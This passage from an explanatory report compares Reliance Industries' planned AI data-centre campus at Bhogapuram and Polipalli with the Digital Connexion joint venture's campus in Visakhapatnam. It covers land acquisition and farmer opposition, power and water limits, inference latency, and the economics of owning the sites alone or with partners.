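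A campus drawing a steady gigawatt uses 8.76 billion units a year, so it would reach the limit on the electricity discount after about three and a half years, not 15. The water limit is much looser. It allows for bills of about ₹368 crore a year, which at $1 per cubic metre would buy some 106,000 cubic metres a day. That is more than twice what cooling towers would evaporate for 1 GW of computers. Either Reliance expects to use evaporative cooling on a large scale, or the state has set a limit the project will never reach.

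### Digital Connexion's separate project

Digital Connexion announced its own campus in Visakhapatnam later in November 2025. It planned to spend about $11 billion on 1 GW of data centres by 2030 and signed a memorandum with the state's Economic Development Board, according to CRN India's *Digital Connexion announces approx 11 bn USD investment by 2030*.

The two projects are easy to confuse because they have the same initial capacity, similar costs and some of the same owners. But the state's May order names only Reliance Industries, while the government's release on the other agreement names the three partners in Digital Connexion, as reported in Construction World's *AP Announces Rs 980 Billion Investment For 1 GW Data Centre*. In April, Outlook Business also counted Digital Connexion's gigawatt separately from Reliance's 1.5 GW.

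| | Reliance's campus | Digital Connexion's campus |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Reliance Industries | Reliance, Brookfield and Digital Realty |
| Location | Polipalli and Bhogapuram, Vizianagaram district | Visakhapatnam |
| Land | 855 acres | 400 acres |
| Planned capacity | 1 GW, later 1.5 GW | 1 GW |
| Investment | ₹1.08 lakh crore in the state's order | ₹98,000 crore |
| Target date | First 500 MW by October 2028 | 2030 |

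Digital Connexion's one-gigawatt figure appears to be the power for the whole site. According to Convergence Now, the company said the campus could draw up to 1,000 MW at peak load. At a PUE of 1.3, that would leave about 770 MW for the computers.

Neither budget seems to include many chips. Under the assumptions used for Meta's building, equipping a gigawatt of capacity would cost $20 billion to $40 billion, about 1.8 to 3.6 times the joint venture's whole budget. Digital Connexion sells colocation, so its customers would normally bring their own computers. Reliance could also sell colocation at its campus, or it could buy GPUs itself, which would cost far more than the published figure.

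### Land, permits and construction

In its May 2026 order, the state approved the allotment of land it had not yet acquired. Reliance is to pay 75% of the land's cost once acquisition begins. Indian law generally requires a state to hear objections and pay compensation before it takes possession, so construction may start long after the land is allotted.

The government has since issued an acquisition notice. On 4 October 2026, farmers met at the Bhogapuram village council office and resolved to fight it together, according to Andhrajyothy's Telugu-language report *ఐక్యంగా పోరాడుదాం* (2026). They objected to putting a data centre on productive farmland. A month later two of them, Alla Saroja and Godla Seshagiri, won local elections as independents after campaigning against the project. Meenakshi and Singaravel still described the data centre as "proposed" in *From US midterms to AP local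 body polls* (2026).

On 6 December a district revenue officer was about to discuss the acquisition with farmers from Bhogapuram East and West, according to Suryaa News (2026), another Telugu outlet. Reliance has assigned that land to its second phase. The first phase, at Polipalli, may face less opposition, but there is no public sign that Reliance has started building there either. Reliance has about 22 months left to open 500 MW by October 2028. The fastest builders have built large AI sites in that time, but they already had the land when they started. Google's data centre in the same area is due to open on 15 August 2028, according to Aruna (2026).

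This also makes it very unlikely that the 44 MW that Reliance expects to finish by April 2027 is in Andhra Pradesh.

Digital Connexion has shown even less evidence of progress. There seems to be no published order giving it land and no report of construction. In June the state announced a plan for power lines to serve 16 data-centre projects around Visakhapatnam with a combined IT load of 9.1 GW. *Andhra unveils power roadmap to attract hyperscale data centres in Vizag* (Srikanth, 2026; the writer is a journalist, not Reliance's finance chief) names five of the investors, including Reliance. Digital Connexion is not among them, but it could be one of the other eleven.

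### Chennai and the smaller inference sites

Digital Connexion has a working data centre in Chennai, on the south-east coast. It opened in January 2024 with about 20 MW of capacity. The campus has room for about 100 MW, a tenth of the capacity planned for Visakhapatnam.

In April 2024, Meta was considering a lease in Chennai for what would have been its first Indian data centre, according to Data Center Dynamics. Neither company seems to have confirmed a deal. The June 2026 statements about Jamnagar don't rule one out. They describe that building as Meta's first "AI-enabled" data centre and first "built-to-suit" capacity in India, and an ordinary lease of a finished hall in Chennai would be neither.

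When Mukesh Ambani introduced the Jamnagar campus in August 2024, he also made a much more modest proposal for several inference sites at existing Reliance premises around the country, which would grow with demand. Reliance does not appear to have published their locations, capacities or opening dates. The "edge" network in its ₹10 lakh crore plan of February 2026 looks like a later version of this proposal.

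Such sites could be useful even at one megawatt of IT load, which would run seven GB300 racks, or about 500 GPUs. Reliance has warehouses, offices and telecom buildings that already have power and fibre, so it could add a few racks without buying land or negotiating with farmers. Many of these buildings would still need liquid cooling and a stronger electrical supply.

### When distance from users matters

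Putting inference near users within India can speed up responses only slightly, although speed is the usual argument for doing so. The table gives the shortest possible network delay for a request and its reply, assuming straight fibre routes.

| User's city | To Jamnagar | To Visakhapatnam |
|---|---|---|
| Mumbai | 5 ms | 11 ms |
| Delhi | 10 ms | 14 ms |
| Chennai | 15 ms | 6 ms |
| Kolkata | 19 ms | 8 ms |

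A second campus would reduce delays most for Kolkata, by 11 milliseconds, which is about how long a model that writes 100 tokens a second takes to produce one token. Users wouldn't notice the difference even in a spoken conversation, so Jamnagar could serve chatbots and the planned "Hey Jio" assistant for the whole country.

Having computers nearby matters more when a machine has to act immediately. A factory camera that stops a conveyor belt when it detects a hand in the wrong place should not have to wait for a response from a data centre in another state, or stop working if a cable is cut. Processing data locally can also reduce the amount sent over the network. A thousand cameras each sending 4 megabits a second would constantly fill a 4-gigabit-per-second link, whereas a computer in the same building could process the video and send only the alerts. Reliance's refineries and warehouses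 would be natural first users.

Small sites use GPUs less efficiently, however, partly because each needs its own copy of every model it runs. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, too much for the memory of any single GPU in a GB300 rack. A large campus can share one copy among many more users and move work between halls when one is busy. A small site has to keep enough GPUs for its own busiest hour, so more of them sit idle the rest of the time. It makes sense to run small models locally for urgent requests and send almost everything else to Jamnagar.

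### Building alone or with partners

Reliance Industries is to design, build, power and manage Meta's data centre at Jamnagar on its own, but in Digital Connexion it shares those jobs with Digital Realty and Brookfield. Digital Realty runs more than 300 data centres worldwide and already has the hyperscalers as customers, while Brookfield is a large investor in infrastructure and renewable energy.

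The difference in capital is large. Reliance agreed in 2023 to take a third of Digital Connexion's Indian companies. If the Visakhapatnam campus costs $11 billion and the partners contribute equally, the split would be roughly as follows:

| | Reliance as sole owner | Reliance with a one-third share |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance's investment without borrowing | $11 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Reliance's investment if lenders provide 60% | $4.4 billion | $1.5 billion |
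| Reliance's share of the profit or loss | All | One-third |

The 60% figure is illustrative, but data-centre owners often borrow heavily once they have signed tenants. A one-third owner can also usually keep a joint venture's debt off its own balance sheet, which would help Reliance if it intends to spend ₹10 lakh crore in seven years.

In exchange, Reliance gives up some control. Where it is the sole owner, it can choose the tenants, reserve halls for Jio, and set both Jio's rent and the price paid to its own solar farm for electricity. Brookfield and Digital Realty would have good reason to object if Digital Connexion paid Reliance too much for power or charged Jio too little rent. Partners in such a venture normally also need one another's consent for large investments, which slows decisions but may prevent a bad one.

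Sole ownership suits Jamnagar, where Reliance already has the land, desalination plants, a grid connection and thousands of engineers. It suits Bhogapuram less well, because the state has to find the land there, and the water and power depend on projects that do not exist yet. A partner with data-centre experience would be more useful at Bhogapuram than at Jamnagar, yet Bhogapuram is the larger of the two Andhra Pradesh projects and the one Reliance has chosen to develop alone.

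The two projects may also compete for the same tenants. Reliance would keep all the profit from a hyperscaler that rented at Bhogapuram, but only a third if the same customer chose Digital Connexion's campus a short drive away. Its partners may have protected themselves with an agreement on who can approach which customers, but none of the three companies has published one. If 2024 reports were right, Meta considered the joint venture's site in Chennai before signing with Reliance alone.
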